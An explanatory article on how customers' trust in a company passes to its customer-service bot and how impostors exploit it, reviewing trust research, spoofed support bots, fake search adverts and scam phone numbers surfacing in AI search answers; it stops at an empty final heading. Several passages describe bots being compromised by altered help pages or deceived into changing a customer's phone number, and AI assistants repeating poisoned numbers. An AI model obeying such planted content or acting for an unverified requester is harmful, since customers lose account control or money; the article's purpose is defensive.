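# Trust in Company Customer-Service Bots: How It Is Exploited and What the Bots Owe Their Users

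## Customer-service bots and the trust customers bring to them

A customer-service bot is software that answers a company's customers by text or voice. Simpler bots follow a script in which the customer picks from a menu or types a keyword and gets a prepared reply. Newer ones run on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write its own replies, and can also send requests to the company's other systems. Banks, airlines and shops have these bots respond first to customers who reach the contact centre, the department or contractor that handles a company's calls, chats and messages, so that human agents don't have to handle routine requests.

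Those requests carry very different risks. A bot can explain a fee or refund rule without access to anyone's records, and a wrong answer can waste the customer's time or lead to a bad decision. Looking up an account exposes private information to whoever is asking. Resetting access, for example by setting a new password or changing the phone number on file, hands over control of the account, and moving money can empty it.

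Several banks extended their bots along that range in 2026. Cincinnati's Fifth Third launched an AI aid inside its app that gets customers to what they need in fewer steps (Crosman, 2026, *Fifth Third injects AI into its mobile app*). In Singapore, Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC added chatbots to their apps that answer plain-language questions about transactions and spending (Chee, 2026, *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking*). By December, the Canadian bank BMO was promoting "agentic" card servicing alongside its financial results (PYMNTS, 2026, *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%*). The industry uses "agentic" for software that carries out a task instead of explaining how the customer can do it.

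Banks are much warier of software they do not run. In one week of October 2026, big US banks settled on the same rule, that a customer's outside AI agent may see the customer's accounts but may not move money on its own. Four of the largest now turn away customers who simply give an agent their login, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Customers have the same problem when a chat window opens under the bank's name and they have to decide, usually in seconds, whether the bank really runs it.

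### What trust is and what it rests on

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, and is willing to depend on the other whether or not it can monitor or control them. Being vulnerable means having something to lose. A customer who asks a shop's bot about opening hours risks a wasted trip, while one who types a one-time code (a short code a company sends to a phone or email to confirm a login or change) into a chat window may be risking everything in the account.

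On this definition, trust is the willingness to take a risk, and typing the code is taking it. Mayer and colleagues pointed out that people often cooperate with a party they do not trust, for instance because they have no alternative. A customer whose card is blocked at eleven at night may think the bot is useless and use it anyway, so a headline such as *Consumers don't trust banks' chatbots. Can this be changed?* (Crosman, 2026) does not necessarily mean that customers avoid the bots. A low opinion of the bot's skill also offers little protection against fraud, since someone can doubt that a bot will solve the problem and never doubt that it belongs to the bank.

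Mayer and colleagues reviewed earlier lists of the factors that make one party seem trustworthy to another, some with as many as ten, and reduced them to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so a customer may rely on a bot to check a balance but want a human to handle a disputed charge. Benevolence is how much the trusted party seems to want to do good to the person trusting it, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means keeping to principles that the person trusting finds acceptable, as when a bank honours its published refund terms.

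Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary independently. A bot may answer quickly and correctly on behalf of a company that hides its fees, and a competent impostor has high ability but intends to harm the customer. People also differ in their general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party. Mayer and colleagues predicted that integrity matters most early in a relationship, because a newcomer can learn about it from third parties, and that benevolence matters more as the two parties deal with each other directly. A customer using a bot for the first time is at that early stage, and nearly everything she has heard about integrity concerns the company behind the bot.

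The definition covers trust in an "identifiable party who is perceived to act and react with volition", and it is doubtful that customers see a bot that way. For a scripted menu, it seems right to treat the company as the party the customer trusts and the bot as its instrument, much as a caller trusts the bank and not the telephone. But when a bot converses fluently, customers may also come to trust the bot itself. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people trust chatbots because of their smooth language, apparent empathy and quick, confident replies, none of which shows that the system is reliable. They recommend thinking of a chatbot as a highly skilled salesperson whose goals the deploying organisation sets.

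This position paper presents no new data and makes a broad claim about chatbots in general. Its comparison of a chatbot to a salesperson is probably not very surprising for an honest bank's bot, since customers know whom the bot works for. The comparison is much more useful when a criminal gang deploys the bot. The bot's fluency then helps the gang, and the customer can see the gang's goals no better than she could see the bank's.

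The other strand of trust concerns the surroundings. In *What is Trust?*, McKnight and Chervany (2000) compared definitions from 65 articles and books and distinguished what they called institution-based trust, the belief that conditions are in place for things to turn out well, whoever the other party is. It has two components.

- Structural assurance is the belief that guarantees, contracts, regulations or legal recourse make success likely. A bank customer may have in mind the bank's licence, the rules on refunding fraud, or the encryption on the connection.
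- Situational normality is the belief that success is likely because the situation looks normal. McKnight and Chervany illustrate it with an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, in which someone mentioned having had a flat tyre and the experimenter asked what that meant. The question was so odd that the other person turned hostile, and trust between them broke down.

Customers may trust a chat window because they believe rules protect them or because the exchange seems normal, and an impostor can exploit either belief. A bank is bound by its licence and the refund rules, but a customer who mistakes an impostor's window for the bank's can feel just as protected when she isn't. Normality is even easier to imitate. A request for a one-time code feels routine because real companies make it all the time, and each genuine request probably makes the next fraudulent one look more ordinary.

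An early study of web shops, *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* (McKnight, Kacmar and Choudhury, 2004), supports this. It followed how people came to trust an unfamiliar web business. Once people were exploring the site, its perceived quality became the main influence on their trust and displaced some of the effect of advertised reputation. Seals from outside bodies were ineffective, as the title indicates. The study is more than twenty years old and dealt with websites, so it is weak evidence for the size of any effect today. Still, an impostor can build a well-made site without spending the years it takes to earn a reputation.

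*Developing and Validating Trust Measures for e-Commerce* has separate measures for disposition to trust, institution-based trust, beliefs about the particular vendor, and the intention to act on those beliefs, and tests them with a hypothetical legal-advice site. Someone answering a single question such as "Do you trust this bot?" could be reporting any of the four.

### How trust passes from a company to its bot

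None of this yet explains why a customer who has never used a bank's bot, and knows nothing of its ability, will give it account details within a minute. Researchers call the missing step trust transfer, in which a person's trust in one party extends to another because the person sees the two as linked. Stewart and Malaga (2003), in *Effects of Web-Based Groupings on Trust Transfer*, trace the idea partly to work on industrial purchasing by Doney and Cannon (1997). Doney and Cannon identified five processes through which buyers come to trust a supplier firm and its salesperson, and tested their model on more than 200 purchasing managers.

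In *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction*, Stewart and Zhang (2002) describe a purchasing study by Doney and Cannon, which found that trust could transfer from the firm to the salesperson or the other way. Doney and Cannon attributed this to trust moving from the better-known party to the less-known one. A bot is in roughly the position of a new salesperson, since the customer knows the firm but not the bot. Doney and Cannon also found that trust in the firm and the salesperson affected buyers' expectations of future dealings, but not their current choice of supplier once the analysis controlled for past experience and performance. If bots resemble salespeople in this respect, trust carried over from the firm should matter most to customers with the least direct experience.

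The process has four steps:

1. There is a source that the person already trusts. For a bank's customer this is the bank, perhaps after years of uneventful dealings.
2. There is a target the person has not tried, such as the chat window that has just opened.
3. The person perceives a link between the two. The window carries the bank's name and colours, or it appeared after a tap on something that looked like the bank's site.
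4. The person forms an initial level of trust in the target, drawing on trust in the source.

*Transference as a Means of Building Trust in World Wide Web Sites* (Stewart, 1999) explains the transfer of trust using balance theory, Fritz Heider's psychological account of how people keep their attitudes consistent. On this account, if a customer trusts her bank and sees a bot as connected with it, distrusting the bot creates an uncomfortable mismatch, which she can most easily remove by trusting the bot too. If the bot treats her strangely, she can instead decide that the bank is worse than she thought, or that the bot does not belong to the bank. The last conclusion would protect her from an impostor, but it requires her to give up a connection that seemed obvious a moment earlier.

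Stewart (2003) tested the theory in an experiment in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web*. A link from one website to another made people more likely to see the two organisations as similar and as having a business relationship, and those perceptions raised their trust in the linked site. Showing a picture of a building on a website, as evidence of a physical store, also raised people's stated intention to buy from it.

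Stewart and Zhang used a similar design, in which people shopped for a laptop, with a computing magazine they trusted and a vendor they had never heard of. In a pretest with 114 usable responses, people who saw any link between the two sites rated the interaction between the organisations 7.59 points higher on the study's measure than people who saw none. Whether the label said "partner" or "advertiser" changed that rating by only 1.80 points. Perceived interaction raised trust in the unknown vendor, with a coefficient of 0.21, while perceived similarity had no detectable effect. Although these are pretest results and the effect on trust is modest, they suggest that people paid far more attention to whether the organisations were connected than to how.

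An unknown site needs a trusted magazine's cooperation to get a link from it, but anyone can link to a famous company. McKnight, Choudhury and Kacmar, in *Trust in E-Commerce Vendors*, listed such links among the tactics that web vendors were already using to borrow trust from established businesses. Stewart and Zhang set out two rival predictions, that an outbound link would raise trust in the unknown site or that it would lower trust in the known one. Their pretest did not settle which was right. If the first is right, an impostor could gain trust for a fake support page by linking to the real bank's privacy notice.

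The third step is the weak point because the theory requires only a perceived link. Trust transfers across a false connection as readily as a true one if the customer believes in it, and she has little evidence to judge by. Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003), in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, observed that shoppers cannot size up a vendor through a web interface as they would face to face. In a chat or a phone call, the customer can usually judge only by a logo, a web address, a phone number and a manner of speaking.

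Logos, web addresses, phone numbers and tone can all mislead. Anyone can copy a logo from the company's own site. An attacker normally cannot take over the exact web address, but can register one that differs by a letter or adds a word such as "support", and few people read an address character by character on a phone. Attackers can often make a chosen number appear on the recipient's screen, or publish their own number as the company's helpline. Clumsy scripts used to give customers some protection by putting them on their guard, but a language model removes most of it because it can write in a bank's house style after seeing a few examples.

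### One blocked card, four bots

Suppose Ruth's card fails at a supermarket till. She opens her bank's app, unlocks it with a fingerprint and starts a chat. The bot checks her account, finds that a fraud filter blocked the card after an unusual purchase abroad, and asks whether the purchase was hers. She says it was. The bank sends a one-time code to her phone, she types it into the chat, and the bot lifts the block. The bot could still have made a mistake, such as misreading the purchase, but no attacker was involved and she really was dealing with her bank.

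Suppose that Ruth searches the web for her bank's helpline and taps a result that an impostor has paid for. It connects her to a spoofed bot, a chat or voice service that an impostor runs under a company's name, instead of the bank's own bot. The window has the right logo and a polite greeting, and the bot asks for her login details "to find the block". The impostor enters them at the real bank's site, the bank sends Ruth a real code, and she types it into the chat. The bank's systems record what looks like an ordinary login by Ruth. In another version, the bot warns her that criminals are inside her account and tells her to move her savings to a "safe" one, which she does. That is authorised payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks the victim into making the payment personally.

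In the next version, Ruth opens the genuine app and reaches the genuine bot. But an attacker has broken into the systems of the chat software's supplier and added a few lines of code that copy whatever customers type. Or the attacker has altered a help page that the bot uses for its answers, so that it gives out a false number for the fraud department. A compromised bot is a company's real bot after an attacker has altered or taken over its code, supplier, data or instructions. Every sign Ruth can check is authentic, and her inference from the bank to the bot is sound, but this does not protect her.

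In the last version, Ruth is not in the chat. A man who has bought her name, date of birth and address contacts the bank's real, unaltered bot. He claims to be Ruth and says he has lost his phone and needs a new number on the account before he can unblock the card. The bot asks for the date of birth, gets it, and changes the number. From then on, the bank's codes go to him. This is a deceived bot, one that acts for an attacker because it does not establish who is asking. Ruth may first notice when a code she expects never arrives.

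The distinction between a compromised bot and a deceived one can be unclear, because an attacker may get a language model to ignore its instructions just by talking to it. A bot is compromised if the attacker has altered its code or data, which may affect every later customer. When a bot is only deceived, the attacker's influence ends with the conversation, and the damage falls on whichever account the attacker asked about. One attack can also enable another, since the details a spoofed bot collects are what someone needs to deceive the real one.

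Three safeguards that often come up in discussions of these bots are easy to confuse. AI disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with a machine. Company authentication lets customers verify that a bot, call or message comes from the company it names. Customer authentication lets the company verify that the person asking is the account holder.

Ruth's four conversations show that one safeguard is a poor substitute for another. The spoofed bot could truthfully announce that it was an automated assistant, so disclosure would not have warned her. Company authentication would have exposed the spoofed bot if she had known to look for it, but the compromised bot would pass because it does belong to the bank. Stronger customer authentication would have stopped the man with her date of birth. In the spoofed case, the bank did authenticate its customer, with the correct password and code.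 A second code of the same kind would not have helped, because Ruth would have typed it into the spoofed chat too.

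## Measuring how much of a brand's trust reaches its bot

Trust transfer theory implies that some of Ruth's trust in her bank will reach the bank's bot, but it does not specify how much. The cleanest evidence would come from giving people the same bot with and without the company's name, but most researchers have used weaker methods.

### Early work in Norway

In 2018, Følstad, Nordheim and Bjørkli interviewed 13 users of customer-service bots about what made them trust one. Some reasons concerned the bot itself, such as whether it understood the question, gave a useful answer and looked professional. Others concerned its context, including the brand behind it, privacy and how risky the request was. Interviews with 13 people can show that users consider the brand, but they can't measure how much it affects trust.

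The same researchers, Nordheim, Følstad and Bjørkli, followed up with a questionnaire in *An Initial Model of Trust in Chatbots for Customer Service* (2019). They invited users to take part at the end of a chat with one of four live bots, each run by a different Norwegian service provider. After dropping unusable responses, they had 154 participants, most of them fairly new to chatbots. On scales from 1 to 7, participants rated their trust in the bot and seven possible influences on that trust. They also explained in their own words what made them trust the bot.

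In the written answers, 41 of 146 people gave correct answers as a reason, 27 gave quick responses, and 25 (17%) gave their trust in the company. The ratings seem to contradict the answers about company trust, because the standardised coefficient for reputation was 0.01, which is indistinguishable from zero. Perceived expertise had the largest coefficient, 0.31, meaning that people one standard deviation higher on expertise tended to be 0.31 standard deviations higher on trust, other things equal. Together the seven influences explained 60% of the variation in trust.

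The ratings and the written answers conflict mostly because of wording. Nordheim and colleagues defined reputation as what people believe others think of the bot, so the ratings didn't measure what customers think of the company. The written answers did cover it, but the question ("What makes you experience trust in this chatbot?") was worded as if everyone trusted the bot, and people often misjudge their own reasons. Every participant had also just used a bot under its owner's name, and without a group that used the same bot under no name, we can't tell from the results how much trust the name added.

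The stakes were also low. Participants rated the risk 2.1 out of 7 on average, and some trusted the bot because they did not have to give it any personal information. One said it could have been different with a more personal question. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether someone like Ruth would type a one-time code into the chat.

### A banking study with the opposite result

Lappeman, Marlie and colleagues (2023), in *Trust and digital privacy*, studied how willing people in South Africa were to disclose personal information to a bank's chatbot. One group saw their preferred bank's brand, and the other saw a fictitious bank. People who saw their preferred bank disclosed less, though they should have disclosed more if a familiar brand lends trust to its bot. They also reported lower trust in the brand. In both groups, people with more privacy concerns disclosed less. Lappeman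 and colleagues concluded that a brand's power is not enough to raise disclosure considerably, and recommended that banks focus on easing privacy concerns.

Unlike the two Norwegian studies, this one compared a real brand with an alternative, and did so in the industry where disclosure matters most. It should count as evidence against the simple view that a known name makes people disclose more, though how strong that evidence is depends on the study's design.

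Lappeman and colleagues describe the design as pre-experimental, meaning that it lacks the controls of a true experiment, usually random assignment. If people were not randomly assigned to a bank, the groups may have differed before anyone saw a bot. For example, more people in the preferred-bank group may have recently argued with their bank about a fee. The design was also "one-shot", meaning that the researchers measured people only once, after they had seen the brand, so there is no earlier measurement to reveal such a difference.

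The sample came from snowballing, in which participants pass the invitation on to people they know. Such a sample cannot represent South African bank customers in general, and it carries less information than its size suggests because friends tend to answer alike. Statisticians express this loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of people in a cluster and r is the correlation between their answers. For illustration, clusters of five with a correlation of 0.1 would give a design effect of 1.4, so 400 respondents would provide about as much information as 286 independent ones. Snowballing makes the result less precise and less general, but it is hard to see why it would favour a fictitious bank in particular, so the lack of random assignment is the bigger worry.

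Suppose the result is real anyway. There are several ways it could have come about:

- People have money at their own bank and none at a fictitious one, so they have more to lose by disclosing to the bot that looks real.
- A preferred bank has a history, including queues, fees and outages, while an invented bank has a clean record.
- Using a bot may cost a trusted brand something. Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2023), in *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust*, link the damage to the size of the audience that people imagine for their information and to a sense of exploitation. A fictitious bank has little trust to damage. The fit is only partial, since Lefkeli and colleagues compared AI with a human, and both South African groups dealt with a bot.

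The result is also less damaging to trust transfer theory than it first appears. The theory requires a trusted source, and the group that saw its preferred bank reported less trust in the brand. That group also disclosed less to the bot, which is roughly what the theory predicts. The result counts more heavily against the assumption that people automatically trust a familiar brand.

### Branded bots and language models

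Many universities now offer staff and students a chatbot that runs on a commercial language model under the university's own name, which allows a useful comparison. Hannig, Trappen and colleagues (2025), in *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI*, surveyed 526 people at a German university and focused their main analysis on the 116 who regularly used both the university's bot and ChatGPT. Both bots ran on the same model by default, and the university had changed little beyond the interface.

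On a five-point scale, these 116 people rated their trust in the university's bot at 3.60 and their trust in ChatGPT at 3.08, a fairly large difference of 0.73 standard deviations. Privacy concerns differed even more, at 2.38 for the university's bot and 3.61 for ChatGPT. Some of that gap is justified, since the university kept chats out of model training and restricted access to its own network. The bots therefore differed in more than their logos, and Hannig and colleagues did not randomly assign anyone to a bot.

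Hannig and colleagues also tested something close to trust transfer. If trust in the university carries over to its bot, people who trust the university more should trust its bot more, and the link should be weaker for ChatGPT, which the university does not run. People who trusted the university more did trust its bot more, but they also trusted ChatGPT more, and the two links were too similar to tell apart. Hannig and colleagues suggest that some people may be more trusting in general. With 116 people the estimate is imprecise, so a modest transfer effect is still possible.

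Another reason for caution is that Hannig and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between 70 people who used only the university's bot and 217 who used only ChatGPT. Comparing two bots may sharpen otherwise vague opinions. That matters for a bank because a customer with a problem usually has no second bot open for comparison.

Smaller studies mostly agree that the organisation behind a bot affects how people judge it. In a master's thesis, Gharbi randomly assigned people to one of three chatbot scenarios with different levels of branding and human-likeness, and found that branding raised perceived competence and warmth. Three scenarios cannot cover every combination of the two features, so their separate effects are harder to identify. *A qualitative study assessing the acceptability of a multi-agent AI Chatbot* reports interviews in South Africa about a bot for HIV and mental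 health support. Participants trusted the bot partly because of its association with the organisations that developed it, although some doubted that it was qualified to give mental health support.

Surveys also repeatedly show that people care about performance. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), reputation did not significantly predict students' trust, but students who saw ChatGPT as competent and consistent trusted it more. This resembles the Norwegian result and has the same limitation, because opinions of ChatGPT are a poor substitute for opinions of a customer's own bank.

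People's experience with a bot may also affect how much they trust the brand. For *Can AI chatbots humanize omnichannel service experiences?*, Chelladurai surveyed 92 people in 2026 after asking them to use the chatbot of HDFC Bank, an Indian bank. People who rated the bot's quality higher also rated the bank's service across its channels higher, and people who rated that service higher reported more trust in the brand. But everyone answered all the questions in one sitting, so the data fit equally well with the explanation that people who already liked the bank rated its bot generously. A company that surveys its customers after a chat will also struggle to tell which way the influence ran.

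In the newer studies, people report more trust and fewer privacy worries when a familiar institution backs a bot, while the South African banking study shows the reverse. But the German university's bot was compared with a commercial service that users already worried about, and the South African banks were compared with an invented bank that had no history. The size of a brand effect depends on what the brand is compared with, and researchers have not yet agreed on a standard comparison.

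### What people report and what they do

Almost all of these findings are based on what people report, but a criminal profits only from what people do, which can differ. In *Exploring chatbot trust*, a survey about banking chatbots in India, trust explained only 11.4% of the variation in people's intention to use them (a correlation of about 0.34). Intentions also predict behavior imperfectly.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to agree with and flatter its user. Warnings about this tendency made people rate the chatbot as slightly less trustworthy, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. The experiment tested personal advice and involved no company's name, so the finding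 may not carry over to a bank's bot. Still, a company that sees stated trust fall after a warning should not assume that its customers have become safer.

Personal data poses a similar problem, because how risky a request feels may have little to do with how risky it is. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot asked people for either facts or feelings, and they described sharing facts as low-risk and easy. Those facts did not include bank credentials, but a card number is also a fact, and giving one to a chatbot may feel much less exposing than admitting to being frightened about money.

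Trust in a bot is calibrated when it matches how reliable the bot is. People who overtrust a bot may miss its errors, while people who undertrust it may ignore a tool that would have helped them. A 20% rise in a bot's trust score does not necessarily benefit its customers, who may just be checking its answers less.

Hannig and colleagues tried to compare users' perceptions of the bots with the bots' performance. Users noticed fewer invented facts from the university's bot than from ChatGPT. But on 50 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the university's bot gave 25 false answers and ChatGPT gave 19. Hannig and colleagues take this as a sign that users may be underestimating the risk. The benchmark is too small to show that the university's bot was worse, since two equally accurate systems would differ by at least that much more than one time in five. However, it does not support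 users' impression that the university's bot was better. Users also reported being equally careful with both bots, although their answers to the questions about caution were not very consistent with one another.

Some people trust or distrust chatbots by default, without adjusting to the particular bot they are using. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), which examined when people check a chatbot's answers, 19 participants said they trusted chatbots by default and 31 said they distrusted them. A company's brand could plausibly strengthen default trust without making anyone better at spotting a bad answer. Gulati and Oliver have called for research that measures the gap between how trustworthy chatbots seem and how far they meet ethical standards. For a customer-service bot, this gap has two parts, because customers need to judge both whether its answers are accurate and whether the company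 would ask for the data it requests.

### How a company could test its own bot

A company can run its own experiment instead of waiting for better studies. It can randomly assign participants to four groups, which differ in whether the chat shows the company's brand and whether the bot's request for data is proper or improper. The main measure is compliance, meaning whether the participant sends what the bot asked for.

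The company first has to decide what its bot never asks for. A bank might treat the last four digits of a card as a proper request and the full online banking password as an improper one. Ruth's bank could not use a one-time code as the improper request, because its real bot asks for one in the chat. A company that can't name any data its bot never requests has found a problem with the bot before recruiting any participants.

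The version with the brand hidden should have the same script, speed and layout as the branded one. Only the name, logo and colours should change, and the new name should be something plain like "Customer support". An invented company would bring back the problem in the South African study, where the comparison bank may have had an appeal of its own. An outside research firm should do the recruiting, since an invitation from the bank would remind every participant of the brand. At the end, the researchers can ask participants who they thought was running the chat, to check that the brand stayed hidden.

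The safest option for the data is to give each participant a practice account with made-up details and a small sum of real money, which gives them a reason to protect it. Each participant also gets a task, such as unblocking the card. The researchers should ask about trust only after the chat, because asking earlier would put people on their guard. They can then check whether the people who reported the most trust were also the ones who complied. They should also note who asked the bot why it needed the information or left to look for a phone number, since both are forms of checking.

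Here is an example with invented compliance rates.

| | Proper request | Improper request |
|---|---|---|
| Brand shown | 80% | 50% |
| Brand hidden | 60% | 40% |

Showing the brand raises compliance with the proper request by 20 points, which makes the service work better. It also raises compliance with the improper request by 10 points, which measures what an impostor would gain by copying the name. The gap in compliance between the two requests grows from 20 points without the brand to 30 with it, so customers distinguish them slightly better when they see the brand. A company that looked only at this gap would miss that more customers also give away their passwords.

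### How many people the test needs

Small groups produce noisy percentages, so the company needs to decide in advance how small a difference it wants to be able to detect. Suppose it wants to catch a rise in improper compliance from 40% with the brand hidden to 50% with the brand shown. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when none exists, and aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. A standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

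n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 comes from 80% power. Here p₁ is 0.40 and p₂ is 0.50.

1. The squared term is about 7.85.
2. The variation within the groups is 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.49.
3. The squared difference is 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01.
4. The result is 7.85 × 0.49 ÷ 0.01, or about 385.

A slightly different version of the formula, which pools the two rates under the assumption of no difference, gives 388 people per group. A sensible target is about 390 per group, or 1,560 across all four groups, before allowing for dropouts.

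The number of people needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. Detecting a rise from 40% to 45% takes about 1,530 people per group. If very few people give up their passwords, and the brand raises the rate from 4% to 5%, detecting the rise takes roughly 6,700 per group. For a large bank, that one extra point could still mean many emptied accounts. Two equal groups drawn from 92 people, the size of Chelladurai's survey, would reliably reveal only a very large effect, such as a rise from 40% to 68%.

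Testing whether the brand changes the gap between proper and improper requests is harder, because the result depends on four noisy percentages. With the invented rates in the table, the gap changes by 10 points, and detecting that change takes about 700 people per group, or 2,800 in total. A company with a limited budget should probably test only the improper request, with the brand shown and hidden. That takes about 780 people and covers what matters most for fraud, but it doesn't measure how much the brand helps with legitimate requests.

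### Ethical limits

A company that runs this test asks people for a password under false pretences, much as a criminal does. It should not run the test on unsuspecting customers in its live chat. The test would deceive people who came for help, and it would show them that the real bank sometimes asks for passwords, which the bank especially does not want them to learn.

Participants should agree in advance to a study of customer-service chats, knowing that the researchers will withhold some details until the end. An ethics committee independent of the team that runs the bot should approve the plan. As soon as the chat ends, the researchers should explain the improper request, tell participants that the company never makes it, and let them withdraw their data. Everyone should receive the full payment, including those who gave the password away. Recent fraud victims should be able to opt out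 before they begin, without giving a reason.

The test must not collect real secrets. A company that finds practice accounts too artificial can have its page record that a participant pressed "send" and discard the text before it leaves the participant's device. Tests with practice accounts need the same safeguard, because people may type a real password anyway. The company should never receive results that identify individuals, or use results to judge a customer's account or a later refund claim.

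Two earlier studies show ways to protect participants. Nordheim and colleagues collected email addresses for their prize draw in a separate form with no link to the answers. Hannig and colleagues involved the university's data protection officer and staff representatives, sought ethics approval first, and let only the project team see the raw data. Neither study asked people for anything a thief could use, so a company running the password test needs stricter protections.

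Asking for consent also affects the results, because participants then know they are in a study. Some may reasonably assume that a responsible organisation is watching and comply more readily than they would at home, while others may look for a trick and refuse everything. Compliance rates are therefore a poor estimate of how many customers would fall for a spoofed bot. Random assignment spreads these reactions evenly across the groups, so the difference in compliance between people who see the brand and people who don't is more reliable, although it could also shrink if most participants are on their guard.

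## How impostors pose as a company's support service

An impostor who copies a bank's name still has to reach the bank's customers. Some impostors wait where customers look for help, such as in search results, AI-written answers and complaint threads. Others contact customers first, by email or phone.

### Adverts that dial a number

Ruth found her spoofed bot through a search result that an impostor had paid for. Impostors also use click-to-call adverts, which start a phone call as soon as someone taps them. In late September 2025, Google showed false adverts of this kind for searches about the mobile network Three, such as "call Three" and "Three mobile help", according to *Scammers are hiding behind Google's 'click-to-call' ads*, an investigation by the British consumer organisation Which?.

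The adverts appeared at the top of the search results, offered round-the-clock support from Three, and led to sites with names like "threemobilephones". Google had verified the advertisers. Andy Cooney, whose security firm Marcode spotted many of the adverts, told Which? that this check only proves that a real company is buying the advert. It does not show that the buyer is connected to the brand.

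Some of the numbers no longer worked. At others, call handlers pretended to work for Three's contact centre, and one asked the Which? researcher for an email address and a Three password. Those details could be enough for a fraudster to move the customer's phone number to their own SIM card and receive any one-time codes a bank sends to that number.

Which? reported nine advertisers to Google, which removed the adverts and suspended the accounts. Most of the websites also went down, but one was still live months later, even though Three had reported it to the registrar, the company its owner had used to register the domain name. Takedowns are worth doing, but they are slow, and impostors can register another name cheaply.

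A company can search for its own name on a phone, adding words a customer in trouble would use, such as "call", "help" and "refund", and note who paid for the sponsored results. It can also watch for new web addresses that contain its name. The phone company Three does this, and because it runs a network, it can also block confirmed fraudulent addresses for its own customers, which a bank or shop can't do.

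### False numbers in AI answers

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above some search results, present phone numbers as fact, without the label an advert carries. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) describes the best-known case. Alex Rivlin, who runs a property company in Las Vegas, needed a shuttle to his cruise ship. He couldn't find Royal Caribbean's number in its app, so he searched Google.

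Rivlin called the number in the AI Overview and reached an impostor who knew what the shuttles in Venice cost and where they stopped. The impostor answered his questions about fees persuasively, offered to waive the shuttle charge, and got him to agree to pay $768. Rivlin thought the unfamiliar company name on the card charge was odd, but he only realised what had happened when two false charges arrived the next day. He cancelled the card and got the charges reversed. The Post's columnist then found the same number listed in Google and ChatGPT as a helpline for other cruise lines, including Disney's.

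A Google spokesman said that AI Overviews and search results work well for common customer-service searches. He added that Google had taken action against several of the false numbers and was working on improvements for "rarer queries like these". OpenAI said that many of the pages behind ChatGPT's answer seemed to be gone, and that the chatbot's information can take time to update.

Impostors post their own phone number beside a company's name on review sites and forums until enough pages repeat it for a search engine or chatbot to treat it as the company's. Some also break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies and leave PDF files there, as Couch-Friedman (2026) describes in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*. In October 2026, she found that Google's AI features were still presenting scam numbers as official ones.

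One of the people she helped was Marcia Hannon, who was rebooking flights on Swiss for six travellers in their 70s and 80s. The phone number on their tickets was disconnected. The airline's chat window showed 47 people ahead of her, and after more than an hour her place in the queue had not changed. She searched Google, dialled the number it displayed, and got an answer immediately. The "agent" emailed a card authorisation form with the Swiss logo, she signed it, and an online marketplace unconnected with the airline tried to charge $4,500. American Express flagged and refused the charge.

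Rivlin and Hannon both tried the company's own channel first. The consumer body European Consumer Centre Germany advises travellers to be suspicious if a person answers immediately, because real airline hotlines usually start with a recording and a wait. A contact centre that is hard to reach drives customers to impostors, so the cheapest countermeasure is probably a working phone number in the app and on every ticket.

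The problem extends beyond travel. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three researchers detected active campaigns against 374 brands, including the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. In these campaigns, callers often reached people who did offer to do the task, but at prices far above the official ones. Google classed the researchers' report as "out of scope" for its program that rewards people for finding security flaws. OpenAI closed it as "not reproducible" because a chatbot's answers vary from one query to the next. Most of the affected companies the researchers contacted said the matter was not their responsibility because nobody had breached their systems.

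False support numbers are bad for a bank because its customers will call them. Graphika's *Dial F for Fraud* found that AI search features gave scam numbers to people who wanted to report fraud, and that the false numbers appeared in searches for Apple Pay, Venmo and Cash App support. People calling to report fraud have already lost money or fear they have, and they expect to discuss their accounts in detail.

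A company can check which support number the main AI assistants give for it. It should include questions about particular tasks, because Google's answers seem weakest there. A user quoted in Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) got a scam number after asking how to fix a misspelled name on a Southwest ticket. Because answers vary, the company should ask each question many times. If a false number appears in 5% of answers, ten tries have only about a 40% chance of catching it, while 59 tries, which a script can run overnight, have a 95% chance.

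A wrong phone number from an AI model doesn't always belong to a criminal. *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, a test by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, counted errors of any kind, which could include outdated numbers. More tellingly for banks, the models supplied a number in 95% of 338 queries about 30 banking brands, and seldom declined to answer or pointed to the bank's website instead.

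The same trick works in other places where people look up a number. Williams (2026), in *Looking For A Business On Google Maps?*, reports that scammers add AI-generated images with false phone numbers to genuine business listings, so a company should check the photographs on its listing as well as the text. A number from a voice assistant is even harder to check, because the customer sees nothing to inspect. AARP's *When You Call Customer Service, a Scammer Could be on the Line* describes an Indiana man who wanted to return a TV stand and asked his phone's assistant for Amazon's customer service. The "agent" told him that his account was full of fraudulent charges and that he might be accused of money laundering, and he sent $34,000 in Bitcoin.

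### Fake accounts that answer complaints

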